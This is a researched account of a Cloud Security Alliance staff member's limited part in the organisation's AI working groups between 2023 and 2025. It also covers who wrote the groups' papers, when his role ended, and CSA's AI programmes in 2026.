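Based on the evidence, Heide was one of two employees who ran one of CSA's four AI working groups after the ChatGPT paper, from November 2023 until about the end of 2024. He did not lead CSA's generative AI research as a whole; volunteers led the writing, and more senior people set the strategy.

### How CSA organised the research

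CSA put its AI work under a new programme, the AI Safety Initiative, and appointed an outsider, Caleb Sima, to chair it. Cloud Security Alliance (2023) announced the appointment on 20 July 2023. Sima had co-founded two security companies and been chief security officer at Robinhood, a share-trading app. His job was to develop CSA's AI strategy and recommend what guidance it should publish. CSA said it was expanding its AI work because the draft ChatGPT paper had been so popular. As one of the paper's ten authors, Heide therefore had some part in how the programme began, but the announcement does not mention him.

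Sima was new to AI and chaired the initiative part-time. He told podcast host Matthew Chiodi in *The AI Episode* that when Reavis offered him the position, he objected that he had been learning about AI for only three months. A part-time chair can set priorities but is unlikely to run the regular meetings of several working groups. That left much of the daily work to CSA's staff.

CSA prepared the initiative at its AI Think Tank Day, a workshop in Bellevue, Washington, on 22 September 2023. The opening speaker was Tal Shapira, co-founder of the security company Reco. Shapira (2023), in *SECtember AI Think Tank Reflections*, writes that experts discussed what CSA should research first and that CSA gave the initiative a "soft launch". He describes presentations by Sima, by Anthropic's security chief Jason Clinton, and by Ken Huang, an AI security consultant who became one of CSA's most active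 volunteers. Huang (2024), in *Book Introduction*, recalls moderating a session there. Neither account mentions Heide, but both are short and may not name every CSA employee who took part.

The formal launch came on 12 December. Cloud Security Alliance (2023) named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners and said that more than 1,500 experts were participating, the most in any CSA initiative. Four working groups had begun to meet:

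- AI Technology and Risk
- AI Governance & Compliance
- AI Controls
- AI Organizational Responsibilities

The last of these was Heide's. It works out who in a company should do what to keep its AI systems secure. In his invitation, he scheduled its first meeting for 20 November, three weeks before the announcement.

An executive council directs the initiative's strategy. A mid-2026 copy of the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Initiative* page lists council members from all five partner companies and from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, with Sima still as chair. Reavis, research head John Yeoh and other senior CSA employees are listed only as observers. Heide is not listed, but he had probably left CSA by then, so the page doesn't show whether he was a member or observer in 2023 or 2024.

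The working groups are below the council and have CSA's usual division between volunteer co-chairs and staff. Some people work at both levels, such as Nick Hamilton of OpenAI, who has a seat on the council and co-chaired Heide's group.

### How much Heide led

The best evidence that Heide had a leading role is Streetman's 2023 profile, which lists ChatGPT first among the research portfolios he managed. But that description may date from the September 2023 interview, before the four groups had started work. At that point, managing the portfolio may have meant little more than managing the first paper.

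In May 2024, CSA's website listed Heide and research analyst Alex Kaluza under "Working Group Leadership", a heading CSA uses for the employees it assigns to a group, whatever their rank. The site's *AI Technology and Risk* page lists only research analyst Josh Buker under that heading and names two volunteers separately as co-chairs. The *AI Governance & Compliance* page likewise lists research analyst Ryan Gifford as leader and security executive MJ Schwenger as co-chair.

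Heide therefore had the same position in one group that junior colleagues had in two others. As a director, he was senior to Kaluza and may have supervised the group's work more than he handled its details, but no source describes how the two divided the work.

The choice of speakers for CSA's webinar on ChatGPT also suggests that Heide's role was limited. In *ChatGPT Security Implications*, Yeoh, Bregg and colleagues discussed the chatbot's effects on cloud computing and security. Two of the three outside experts, Eric Cohen and Lars Ruddigkeit, co-wrote the first paper. Yeoh, CSA's head of research, was the only CSA employee on the panel. He was not an author of the paper, but CSA chose him over its two leading staff authors, Kurt Seifried and Heide. One undated panel is weak evidence, though, because either man could have been unavailable, and Heide did discuss the paper with the press.

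The two press releases about the initiative quote six people, none of them Heide. This alone would mean little, because launch announcements usually quote chief executives and well-known partners. But CSA quoted Heide in its 2024 release on Top Threats, which suggests that it considered him a spokesman for that research and not for AI.

Goldin's biography of September 2024 lists Heide's current research without mentioning AI. He was almost certainly still working on the subject, since his invitation had scheduled a meeting of the AI group for 23 September, the day the biography came out, and CSA credited him on an AI paper four weeks later. AI was probably a secondary part of his job, because someone in charge of CSA's largest initiative would hardly have left it out.

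### Who wrote the later papers

Cloud Security Alliance (2024) announced the first three papers from the new working groups on 6 May 2024. Heide's group produced *Core Security Responsibilities* 24 weeks after its first scheduled meeting. Cloud Security Alliance credits Ken Huang and Jerry Huang, a software engineer, as the paper's lead authors. Ken Huang was also a co-chair, along with Hamilton, Chris Kirschke of the supermarket company Albertsons and Sean Wright of Universal Music Group. The paper had 47 reviewers.

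Heide appears under "CSA Global Staff" with Kaluza, Marina Bregkou and two graphic designers. He received the same weaker kind of credit on the Top Threats reports.

The lead authors' other work also suggests that much of the paper's expertise came from their circle of volunteers. Both Huangs, Hamilton and Wright had worked on Ken Huang's book *Generative AI Security*, which has chapters on data security and model security, two of the paper's three main subjects. Ken Huang also lists Yeoh and CSA's chief technology officer, Daniele Catteddu, among the book's co-authors, but not Heide.

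The paper begins with an idea Heide had promoted. It adapts the shared responsibility model to AI by dividing an application into three layers. The platform layer includes training, hosting and securing the model. The application layer passes users' requests to the model, sometimes adding information from company records, and checks what goes in and out. The usage layer covers employees' accounts and training, and rules for acceptable use.

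As in the cloud, the division of responsibility depends on the service. For example, a company that runs its own model on rented servers has to secure everything from the training data upwards. For each duty, the paper also sets out which roles in the company do the work, answer for the result, give advice or need to be kept informed.

Heide may have encouraged the group to extend the model to AI, but the model was already standard in cloud security, and the credits don't connect him with this passage.

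A second paper from the group, on governance, risk management and culture, followed on 21 October 2024. The Cloud Security Alliance's page for the paper acknowledges ten people without saying what each did. Bregkou, also an employee, is third, among the volunteers, while Kaluza, Heide and Seifried are the last three. If CSA put the writers first, Bregkou contributed more to the text than Heide, though the order could be arbitrary. The paper also covers "shadow AI", AI tools that employees use without the security team's knowledge. This resembles Heide's warning about departments that buy cloud services on their own, but again it was a common concern.

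The third paper, on AI tools and applications, came out on 28 January 2025. CSA says it covers defences against prompt injection, among other subjects. Those defences were missing from the ChatGPT paper's recommendations for businesses. CSA's page names no contributors, but Heide could have worked on the paper, because most of the drafting must have happened in 2024, while he was still hosting the group's meetings.

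There is even less reason to connect Heide with the other groups' papers. *AI Resilience* (2024), from the Governance & Compliance group, proposes a way to rate the quality of AI systems based on an analogy with biological evolution. CSA's page for it names no contributors either, and Heide was not one of the group's listed leaders.

Heide has two confirmed credits on CSA's AI papers after 2023. Both are for his own working group, and neither lists him as an author.

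### When his role ended

Changes to CSA's website narrow down when Heide left. In mid-January 2025, CSA still listed him as Technical Research Director on the page for the October paper. The same title appeared on a mirrored copy of the working group's page, where CSA was inviting comments on another draft until 2 February. By April, CSA listed him on the group's page without a title.

CSA's website appears to show people's current titles even on old publications, so Heide's missing title is evidence about his later status there. On the page for the 2023 paper *Security Implications of ChatGPT*, Bregkou had a more senior title in mid-2025 than in January 2025. CSA had evidently updated its staff profiles, and Heide's no longer listed a job.

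He most likely left between January and April 2025, or slightly earlier if CSA was slow to update his profile. A change of position within CSA could also explain a temporarily missing title, but not his absence from the August 2026 staff list. Kaluza is not on that list either, so both employees who ran the group in 2024 have apparently left.

### CSA's AI work in 2026

CSA now runs much of its AI work through its charity, the CSAI Foundation, which has seven programmes on subjects including the behaviour of AI agents, education and certification. Rich Mogull, CSA's chief analyst, discussed the foundation's launch with Alan Shimel in *Bridging the Gap*. They also discussed a new AI Security Maturity Model, which companies can use to assess their security and plan improvements.

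The newest programme is a centre for protecting and recovering data and systems when companies use AI agents. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced it on 3 August with Rubrik, which sells data backup and recovery, as founding partner. CSA describes the centre as vendor-neutral, but its main benefactor has a commercial interest in what the centre recommends companies buy.

The AI Controls Matrix is the AI counterpart to CSA's Cloud Controls Matrix. CSA opened it for comment in January 2025, around the time Heide's role ended, and is building an assurance scheme on it so that providers can show customers how they secure their AI services. The CSAI Foundation is now adding controls for catastrophic risks from AI, which it plans to test in pilot audits. The foundation also offers a certificate for individuals, the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE), developed with Northeastern University.

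CSA also seems to have merged some of its working groups. On its mid-2026 page for the initiative, CSA still mentions four AI groups but shows only two, AI Safety and AI Controls. CSA lists Catteddu among the leaders of AI Controls.

Yeoh, now chief scientific officer, and Hillary Baron, an associate vice president, are CSA's most senior research staff. CSA also lists Seifried as chief innovation officer. In November 2026, CSA's *AI Safety Working Group* page listed Buker and Gifford as the group's staff leaders, and Ken Huang and Kirschke among its volunteer co-chairs.
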